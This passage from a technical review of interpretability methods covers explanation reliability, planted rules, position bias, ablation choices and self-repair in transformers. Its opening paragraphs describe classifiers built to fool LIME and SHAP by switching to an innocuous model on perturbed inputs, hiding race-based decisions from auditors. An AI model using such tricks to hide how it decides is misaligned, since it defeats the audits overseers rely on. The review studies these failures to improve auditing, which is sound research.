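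The SHAP results are somewhat weaker than they look. The classifiers built to fool LIME agreed with f on every real record, but those built to fool SHAP agreed on only 91% of records for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. If ψ agrees with f half the time by chance, 75% agreement means the classifier applied ψ to about half of the real records. Race did not affect the classifier's output for those records, so SHAP's explanations were correct to leave it out.

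This is the clearest form of the out-of-distribution confound because the classifier's behaviour on altered inputs is unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. The explanations describe ψ fairly well, but f makes the decisions about real people. Slack and colleagues also varied how well the third model could detect altered copies. When that model could not distinguish them from real records, race again ranked first in both LIME and SHAP, so the unfamiliar inputs had hidden its importance.

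An honest developer would not build such a switch, so these percentages do not estimate how often explanations of ordinary models fail. But as with this classifier, an ordinary model's training data largely do not determine how it responds to altered inputs. A text classifier would be easier to rig if the auditor used a mask symbol, because the classifier would only have to check for that symbol.

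Gradient-based importance scores can also be misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) combines an accurate model with a second one that gives every label the same probability but has large gradients for irrelevant words. The merged model has large gradients for those words even though its predictions follow the accurate model.

### Planted rules in large language models

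*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) put the rule in the instructions. The models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. An instruction might tell the model to classify a routine medical note as "immediate" if it contains the code word "velvet" or "cobalt". Delaunay compared attribution methods on four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, using only the cases in which the model obeyed the rule. The smallest model obeyed 34% of the rules, and the other three obeyed 88% to 94%.

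The table gives the precision of each method, with 22 to 28 tests per rule.

| Code words needed | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both of two | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Either of two | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any of three | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Leave-one-out was perfect until the code words became redundant. When either of two code words was enough on its own, deleting one left the probability of "immediate" between 0.97 and 0.999. The ranking then depended on tiny differences, so an unrelated word could easily rank above a code word. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies of the text that keep nearly all the words or almost none, and a code word left nearly alone shows its full effect. KernelSHAP needed up to 512 runs of the model per text.

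The Shapley values that KernelSHAP approximates cannot distinguish "either" from "both", as the OR and AND functions showed. A score for the pair can:

interaction(a, b) = u(a and b) − u(a only) − u(b only) + u(neither)

The interaction is −1 for OR (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) and 1 for AND (1 − 0 − 0 + 0). A negative value means that the words can replace each other, and a positive value means that they work together. Delaunay correctly identified "either" rules in 89% to 100% of cases when he computed such interactions from log-odds, and in 57% to 82% when he computed them from probabilities.

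These rules were in the prompt, so the models did not have to learn them. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that a method can then succeed by picking up the written rule instead of recovering what the model has learned. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden decision trees that used one to four of ten named fields. For example, a tree might depend on whether logging is off and whether a risk estimate exceeds 70.

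A second language model then had to work out each rule from ten example decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. Its score for naming the right fields was F1, which penalises both missed and wrong fields. For models with no training in explaining themselves, it scored 61.6% from the examples alone, 73.6% with gradients, and 78.4% with relevance patching, a refined gradient method. Tools based on the model's internal representations hardly helped. The main comparison had no erasure method, so it supports using gradients but doesn't show that erasure would do worse.

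### Preferences for certain words and positions

The expected distribution of token importance is also known when a model has nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these sequences, with ten random seeds each, and the models performed at chance. Over many sequences, the token ranked most important should therefore appear in each position about equally often.

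Kamp and colleagues found that importance was not spread evenly. They measured the departure from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the full stops and commas, plain gradients had a distance of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. In ModernBERT, they strongly favoured the first token. LIME's distances were 0.23 for BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and the same average on the third, but it had more lexical bias, a preference for particular tokens, on all three.

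Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal any of this. On sequences of distinct punctuation marks, both were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. This is reasonable, since removing a token can't change a prediction much when the prediction hardly depends on any token. But it means these measures can't detect a method that always marks the same position as important.

Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the attribution methods, because the data give the model no reason to prefer a position. But a model that has learned nothing useful may still respond slightly more to its first token than to the rest, and a ranking would put that token first however small the difference. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that the importance of each position in language models stayed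 almost the same when the words were scrambled (a correlation above 0.99), which suggests that the models themselves respond more to some positions. But the study measured importance with a gradient-based method, which could itself be consistently biased towards some positions.

In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the models on a task they could learn, detecting statements about causes. Each positive text joined three such statements, and every set of three appeared in all six possible orders. Both models scored above 0.98 (F1). Because the orders were balanced, the top-ranked token should have fallen in the first, second and third sentences equally often, but for BERT it fell in the last sentence slightly more often. Anyone who compares attribution methods on real text should therefore shuffle the sentence order where the task allows it, because a preference for late words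 may otherwise look like evidence about the content.

### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can remove the remaining doubt about what a model does by setting its weights themselves. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small recurrent networks by hand so that they solved simple tasks perfectly. All five attribution methods he tested produced wrong heat maps for these networks.

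*Tracr* automates this for transformers by compiling a readable program into weights, and its 2023 paper proposes such models as test cases for interpretability tools. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 programs with their compiled transformers. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known algorithms, which makes their weights more realistic than compiled ones. Researchers have so far used *InterpBench* mainly to compare methods that find the components responsible for a behaviour, not methods that score input tokens.

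*InterpBench* describes its benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not be faithful on large ones. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their decision trees. The argument is plausible for models that learned their rules through ordinary training, but weaker for compiled models, because hand-set weights may make a method fail for reasons that do not arise in trained networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. A method's success on a compiled model is even harder to generalize than its failure, since a compiled model runs one short program while a language model combines many weak clues.

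### Partial reliance on natural words

Most planted rules are all-or-nothing, and they often use a word that no real text would contain. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews instead. During training, one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, at a frequency the researchers could vary.

When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2 correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews when they kept their original names, but 54.3% when they contained the "negative" actor's name. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, it misclassified every test review with a contradictory name. Even when the names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the expected label 80% of the time, accuracy on test reviews with a contradictory name fell by 4 points.

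In the weaker settings, both the name and the rest of the review affect the model's decision, as is usual for words in real text. Replacing one actor's name with another leaves an ordinary sentence, so Eshuijs and colleagues could measure the name's effect without leaving a gap or inserting a mask symbol. An experimenter could compare that effect with the name's leave-one-out score in the same review to test whether the score has the right size as well as the right rank.

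## Blocking information inside the network with zero, mean or resampled values

Few words can be replaced as easily as one actor's name with another. An experimenter with access to a model's internals can instead keep the whole text and block the paths that carry one token's information to the others. The input then has no gap or mask symbol, but the experimenter still has to choose a value to replace the blocked information at each point in the calculation.

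### Two ways to cut off a token

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, write the attention calculation, with queries q, keys k and values v, in three steps:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_w exp(s_iw)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

Here s_ij is the score, d the length of the query and key vectors, a_ij the attention weight and o_i the head's output.

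Attention blocking sets the score of the unwanted token to minus infinity. The exponential of that score is 0, so the token gets no weight and the other weights grow, as they do after a deletion. The attention mask that did well on BERT and RoBERTa in the comparison by Hase and colleagues works this way. Value zeroing, proposed by Mohebbi and colleagues, sets the token's value vector v_j to zero and leaves all scores and weights unchanged.

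In the following invented example, the values are single numbers and the experimenter wants to cut off token B.

| Token | Original weight × value | B blocked | B's value zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 | 0.714 × 2 = 1.43 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 × 4 = 1.20 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| C | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.20 | 0.286 × (−1) = −0.29 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.20 |
| Head output | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.80 |

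Value zeroing lowers the output by 1.20, which is exactly what B contributed. Blocking lowers it by only 0.86, because A and C take over B's share of the weight. In general, the head's output changes by

blocking: a_ij / (1 − a_ij) · (o_i − v_j)

value zeroing: −a_ij · v_j

The two methods can therefore disagree completely. If a token's value equals the head's output, blocking the token has no effect on that head, even when the token has most of the attention weight and zeroing its value would greatly shrink the output. Blocking an attention sink, whose value is close to zero, greatly enlarges the head's output, while zeroing the sink's value hardly changes the output.

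Blocking B also gives the same result as keeping all the weights and replacing B's value with the weighted average of the other tokens' values, which is 1.14 here (1.00 + 0.3 × 1.14 − 0.20 = 1.14). So choosing between the two methods means choosing whether to replace B's value with a local average or with zero.

An experimenter can also set the weight a_ij to zero after the softmax. This has the same effect on o_i as value zeroing if the other weights are left unchanged, and is the same as blocking if they are rescaled. A description such as "we set the attention weights to zero" is therefore incomplete unless the writer states whether the other weights were rescaled. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, explored an edit of this type in a single layer as a way to use less compute than rerunning the whole model for each piece of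 text they removed.

Mohebbi and colleagues zero a token's value in all heads of one layer and measure the cosine distance between the layer's old and new output vectors at position i. They zero the value because changing the token's vector at the start of the layer would also change its query and key. The heads would then distribute their attention differently, and the measurement would reflect a pattern that the original text never produced. Because the vectors are compared after the feed-forward network, the score covers the whole layer.

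Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on BERT with sentences in which one word settles the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Value zeroing assigned more importance to these deciding words than raw attention weights did, and the attention weights did worse than random scores. Value zeroing correlated only weakly with ordinary erasure, though more strongly than any other method compared. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. This doesn't show which of the two is wrong, because the erasure scores came from inputs with a gap in them, while the value-zeroing scores came from single layers and had to be combined by an approximation.

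### Routes that stay open

Suppose a model reads four tokens, A B C D, and predicts the next token from its vector at D. To measure A's contribution, an experimenter blocks D's attention to A in one layer. Information about A can still reach D in any other layer. Blocking D's attention to A in every layer still leaves an indirect route, in which information moves from A to C in the first layer and from C to D in the second.

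To close the indirect routes as well, the experimenter has to block A for all other positions in all layers. Nothing about A's identity can then reach B, C or D, but they keep their original positions, so the model may still respond to the visible text starting at the second position. The method also cannot remove the last token of a prompt, because the model makes its prediction from that token's own vector in the residual stream.

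Value zeroing leaves another way for information about the token to affect the output, even when the experimenter applies it in every layer, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did, because the token's key still affects the attention weights. Suppose a head gives "superb" a weight of 0.6 but would give "dull" only 0.1 in the same place. After value zeroing, the other tokens have a combined weight of 0.4 with "superb" and 0.9 with "dull", so the head's output still depends on which word was there, and later layers may respond to the difference. Blocking removes the key from the calculation, so the weights of the other tokens no longer depend on the missing word.

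Blocking is therefore better for measuring how the model would behave if a token were hidden, while value zeroing is better for measuring what the token contributes through attention without removing it from the softmax.

Zeroing a value may also remove more than the token's own information. In BERT, every value vector includes a learned constant b that is the same for all tokens. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the head's output always includes b in full. Zeroing v_j removes a_ij · b from that output, even though b doesn't depend on token j. Overwriting the output of an entire component causes the same problem, often on a larger scale.

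### Four replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual ways of ablating a component such as an attention head. Let A(x) be the component's output for input x.

| Ablation | What replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of A over a set of reference inputs |
| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is a reference input drawn at random |
| Optimal | the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least on average |

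None of these replacements depends on x, so the component no longer carries any information about the input. Counterfactual ablation instead replaces the component's output with its output on an edited copy of x that differs only in the relevant detail. The copy shares most of its tokens with x, so some information about x remains.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information that later components needed, and this is the harm an importance score should measure. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which may make the model treat x as a different input or may conflict with the remaining components in a way that never happened in training. Two invented examples show how the choice of replacement affects how much of the harm comes from each.

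In the first case, a head's output is a number between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and a later unit turns on whenever it receives more than 3, so the unit is on for every input. It stays on if the experimenter replaces the head's output with 5 or with its value from another input, but zero turns it off. If the rest of the model depends on that unit, zero ablation will make the head look very important, although the differences between inputs never affected the unit. The model does depend on the head's output, but only as a constant. Someone who plans to delete heads to make the model smaller needs to know about this dependence, but it doesn't explain why the model treats two texts differently.

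In the second case, the output is −1 for half of the inputs and +1 for the other half. The mean is 0, a value that never occurs, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. A later unit that responds only to values between −0.5 and 0.5 would be off for every real input and on after the ablation. Resampling avoids this because it always supplies −1 or +1, but half the time it supplies the wrong value for the input.

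The wrong value can raise the loss substantially. Suppose the sign determines which of two labels leads by 3 logits, and the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct label.

| Replacement | Probability of the right label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.05 |
| Mean (0) | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 0.953 or 0.047, equally often | 1.55 |

Both ablations give an average probability of 0.5, but resampling more than doubles the loss because it makes the model confidently wrong on half of the inputs. The component carries no information about the input in either case, so the difference is due to spoofing.

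Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a fixed value can. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's output, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent and prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input gives a lower average loss. A method that draws replacements at random, independently of the input, has an average loss equal to the average of g over its draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). In the two-label example, a* is 0.

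### What the reference inputs have in common

Mean ablation needs a set of reference inputs, and so does resampling. Write the component's output as

A(x) = μ + [A(x) − μ]

where μ is the average over the reference inputs. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only the part in brackets, and resampling swaps that part for the corresponding part from another input. Anything that is the same for all the reference inputs therefore survives both.

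Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain how this applies to indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which GPT-2 has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The reference prompts use the same sentence templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Replacing a component's output with its output on such a prompt deletes information about which name appeared twice, but not the information that a name should come next, because that is true of every prompt in the set. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether the model relied on the words "bought flowers for".

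A compiled transformer shows this more exactly because its program is known. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that were "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the token positions it carries. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling leaves them unchanged, while zero ablation removes them. Earlier researchers had treated the connections that matter under zero ablation as the correct answer, and three search algorithms based on resampling had failed to find them all. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct answer as the connections that matter under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components. All three algorithms then found exactly the correct set.

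Miller and colleagues advise researchers to use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that determines that a name is needed, and mean ablation if they want to treat it as given. Averaging over a wider set of reference inputs may be a better way to include it. Most next words in ordinary text are not names, so the average would contain little of the information that a name is needed, and the experimenter would not have to set every component to an arbitrary zero. But values from unrelated text fit the rest of the prompt less well, which makes spoofing more likely.

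### How much the choice changes the results

Zero is not always the most damaging replacement. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed increasing numbers of feature maps (each the output of one filter over the whole image) from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means.

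The likely reason is that these networks use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, so zero is a normal output and indicates that a feature is absent. If a unit outputs 0 for 90% of images and 5 for the rest, zero matches its output on 90% of images and the mean, 0.5, matches it on none. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors, which has no comparable default value, so there is little reason to expect the same result for heads.

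For GPT-2-small on the names task, Li and Janson found large differences in the other direction. They ablated attention heads and feed-forward networks one at a time and measured how much the loss rose. The table gives the rise for the median component and the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation perhaps the best of the earlier measures when a suitable edited prompt exists.

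| Ablation | Rise in loss under optimal ablation, as a share of the rise under this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, resampling nearly six times and mean ablation three times. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, since the best constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacements do. This follows from their definitions, but the best constant is not necessarily neutral. Gradient descent tunes it to preserve the model's answers on one task, and could settle on a value that no real input produces but that pushes later components towards the right answer. The optimal score is therefore safest to treat as a lower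 limit on the damage. For ranking components, the correlations matter more, and on these zero ablation does clearly worst, while mean ablation and resampling are almost equal.

The same idea works for hiding a token. To find out where GPT-2-XL recalls facts, earlier researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and then restored parts of the network to their original values. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. The drop was smaller with noise probably because noise leaves part of the subject's information intact. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with the constant, so how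 important these layers seemed depended on how the subject was hidden.

Circuit scores are even more sensitive. A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly performs a task by itself, and a common test is to ablate everything else. On the names task, the score is

recovered = (lead of the right name after ablation) / (lead in the full model) × 100%

where the lead is the difference in logits between the two names. The researchers who described the best-known circuit for this task reported 87%. They replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with means, and did so separately for each token position. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and kept the circuit the same:

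| Change in procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the means from more reference prompts | Higher |

The difference between resampled values and means was statistically significant for components but not for connections. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

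The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the leads after ablation are 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 2/2.25 = 89%, whereas averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. On real prompts, a few individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, as happens when the full model's lead is close to zero. Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same procedure, so the published percentages are not comparable.

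### When zero and mean give the same answer

Several papers from 2026 used zero ablation and then checked their conclusions with mean ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads that matter most for mathematics. Zeroing the top five of the model's 1,024 heads lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60.2 points, and replacing their outputs with means lowered it by 55.4. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the losses were 40.6 and 36.3 points. Scores on general language tests fell by 1.0 point with either method. Zeroing five random heads changed arithmetic accuracy by about 1 point and GSM8K accuracy by about 6.

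The differences between zero and mean replacement are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 4 to 9 points), so the main finding does not depend on which replacement is used. The slightly larger losses under zero replacement may also arise because Bair and colleagues selected these heads by zeroing them. A search using means might have found different heads.

Their comparison leaves out the heads for which the replacement value is most likely to matter. Bair and colleagues also found a few "universal" heads in the first two layers whose removal damages almost everything. Zeroing one of them lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points and general scores by 37.9, and the model began to repeat itself. One would expect such broad damage if a head supplies a constant that later components depend on, like the head with outputs from 4 to 6. Mean ablation would keep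 the constant, so it could test this explanation, but Bair and colleagues used it only for the mathematics heads.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero and mean ablation more broadly, across five models and six tasks. They found a circuit for each task, ablated it, and recorded the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. The losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward networks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

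The correlation of 0.97 may be partly due to the size of the intervention. In the two Gemma models, one of the selection methods produced circuits that included most of the 26 feed-forward networks, and removing so many would ruin most tasks whatever replaced them. Two sets of results can also correlate highly when one is consistently larger than the other. Li and Subramani measured a circuit's specificity as the loss from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating other tasks' circuits. With one selection method, this difference averaged 29.4 points for neurons under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation, and in Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 19.9 to 32.2. Neuron circuits were much more specific than circuits of larger components under both kinds of ablation, but a claim about how specific they are would need to state which replacement was used.

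Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights, rather than outputs, to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each and classified the resulting language errors. Setting the weights to their averages gave similar results. They caution that damaging the query or key weights also changes how widely attention spreads. The extreme case follows from the attention formula. If all the key weights in a layer are zero and there are no constant terms, every score is 0 and each of n tokens gets a weight of 1/n, so the heads average over the whole text instead of selecting from it. Zeroing all the value weights instead makes the heads output nothing, so the kind of damage zeroing simulates depends on which weights are zeroed.

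The 2026 checks agree most on coarse questions, such as whether removing a few heads destroys one ability and spares others. That agreement does little to support precise scores, rankings of components with similar effects, or percentages compared between studies, so for these an experimenter should report results from at least two replacements. The replacements are most likely to disagree when a component's average output is large compared with its variation. If the outputs fall into separate clusters, the mean is suspect, and a resampled value or an optimal constant is a better second test. Experimenters can check for both conditions before choosing, using the outputs they record to compute a mean.

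## Redundancy and self-repair after removal

A well-chosen replacement value limits the false information that an ablation adds, but the output may still change very little because other parts of the network compensate for the ablated component. With redundancy, another route to the same answer was already active and stays active. With self-repair, a later component changes its contribution once the earlier output is gone. This change comes only from the later component's different input, since the weights stay fixed.

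In this invented example, heads A and B both support the right answer. Each number is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

| | Lead before removing A | Lead after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 3 from A + 3 from B = 6 | 3 from B = 3 |
| Self-repair | 3 from A + 0 from B = 3 | 2 from B = 2 |

In the redundant case, removing A lowers the lead by the full 3 logits A supplied, but lowers the probability of the right answer only from 0.998 to 0.953. Measuring in logits therefore captures A's full contribution here, though it would not if a later component computed an OR, detecting only whether at least one head was active. With self-repair, even the change in logits underestimates A's contribution, because A supplied 3 logits but removing it lowers the lead by only 1.

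Redundancy and self-repair can both happen with tokens. "Superb" and "moving" in the film review were redundant, and the softmax in an attention head can produce a simple form of self-repair. Suppose a head gives "superb" a weight of 0.6, "moving" 0.3 and the other tokens a combined 0.1, and that the value is 1 for each adjective and 0 for the rest. The head's output is 0.9. If deleting "superb" leaves the other scores unchanged, the weight of "moving" grows to 0.75. The output then falls by only 0.15, although "superb" had contributed 0.6.

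### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small performs the names task from the previous section, in which "Mary" is the right completion and "John" the wrong one. Three attention heads near the end of the network, which they called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three heads with means, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

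They then searched again, with the name movers still removed, for heads that directly affected the output. They called the eight strongest heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". These heads therefore seem to reflect both redundancy and self-repair.

The discovery led Wang and colleagues to test whether their proposed circuit C responds to further removals as the whole model M does. For any set K of heads in the circuit, they computed

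incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average lead of the right name. If a model had two identical circuits and researchers had found only one, removing that one would leave C with nothing while M carried on as before. For their circuit of 26 heads, which includes the backups, the score was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. Their account of the model under ablation was therefore still far from complete.

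Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work when parts are missing.

### Direct and total effects

Self-repair also occurs in models trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied one such model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured in two ways how important each layer was for the model's top answer.

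The total effect is the usual result of an ablation. The experimenter replaces the layer's output a with an output a′ from another prompt and lets all later layers react. The direct effect counts only what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with every other component held at its original output:

total effect = logit(a′, others recomputed) − logit(original run)

direct effect = logit(a′, others as in the original run) − logit(original run)

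Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so the experimenter can compute the direct effect without rerunning the later layers. The experimenter multiplies the change in the layer's output by the matrix that produces the logits, keeping the final normalisation at its original scale.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information they need. Later layers partly compensated for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect. Many feed-forward layers had also been lowering the logit of the top answer, which the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was ablated.

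Two toy equations separate these responses. Let the output be y = x + f, where x equals some input u in the intact model and f is a later component:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 3, the values are:

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, x set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

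In both cases the total effect is 0, the direct effect is a loss of 3, and f rises by 3 after the ablation. Only the value of f in the intact model distinguishes them. With erasure, f already cancelled x before the ablation, so a total effect of 0 is correct and x had no net influence. With self-repair, x supplied the whole output of the intact model, but the total effect is still 0 because f replaces x after the ablation.

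McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in the real model by summing the changes in direct effect across all layers after the ablated one. Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Nearly all of the compensation there came from feed-forward layers erasing less after the ablation. Other attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. The small total effects around layer 23 therefore mostly reflect erasure that was already happening before the ablation, and the name "Hydra" describes only part of what happened.

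The result shows that self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor models that tolerate the loss of a component, as dropout does.

### Measuring self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single attention heads. They define

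self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After resampling from unrelated text, the head usually adds about 0, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because later components have become less helpful.

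The measurement covered a million tokens with Pythia-1B and was repeated on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. Since a head tends to matter on only a few tokens, a separate analysis covered the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. For many heads in later layers, self-repair partly offset the effect of removal on average.

Self-repair varies greatly between tokens, which the averages obscure. For some heads in Pythia-410M, repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, so removing the head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. For another head, the direct effect had no clear correlation with the change in the logit. Some of this variation may come from the ablation itself, since McGrath and colleagues found that results varied considerably with the prompt that supplied the replacement. Because of this variation, an experimenter cannot correct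 a single ablation score by adding back a standard percentage for self-repair.

Part of the repair comes from single neurons that erase some of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the final feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so freezing a short fixed list of neurons would not remove the problem.

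### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No other head or neuron can be affected by removing one of these heads, because attention and feed-forward networks run in parallel in this model. The only step left is LayerNorm, which divides the final vector by a number S proportional to the vector's length.

Let r be the final vector, h the change that the ablation makes to it, and L the direction that corresponds to the correct token. Leaving fixed bias terms aside, the logits before and after the ablation are

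logit = (r · L) / S

logit′ = (r · L + h · L) / S′

The direct effect uses the original scale, so ΔDE = (h · L) / S. Substituting this into the second line gives logit′ = (S/S′) · (logit + ΔDE), and therefore

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If S′ is smaller than S, the first term is positive for any token with a positive logit. For example, if the logit is 10, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then Δlogit = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Self-repair is therefore 0.19, which means a 2% change in the scale has made up for 38% of the head's contribution.

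The scale S′ tends to be smaller because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the scale fell in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping, which is another reason to avoid zeros as a replacement value.

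Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen the gaps between tokens but cannot change their order. It makes up for lost confidence without restoring any of the information the head carried.

On average, LayerNorm repaired about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda present this figure as a rough indication, and they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Rescaling also cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the normalisation at its original scale, and those heads still showed about 80% of their growth in importance after the name movers were removed.

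### Whether the compensation was already there

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one: a fixed relation between components that exists before any ablation. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the strength of the model's verdict.

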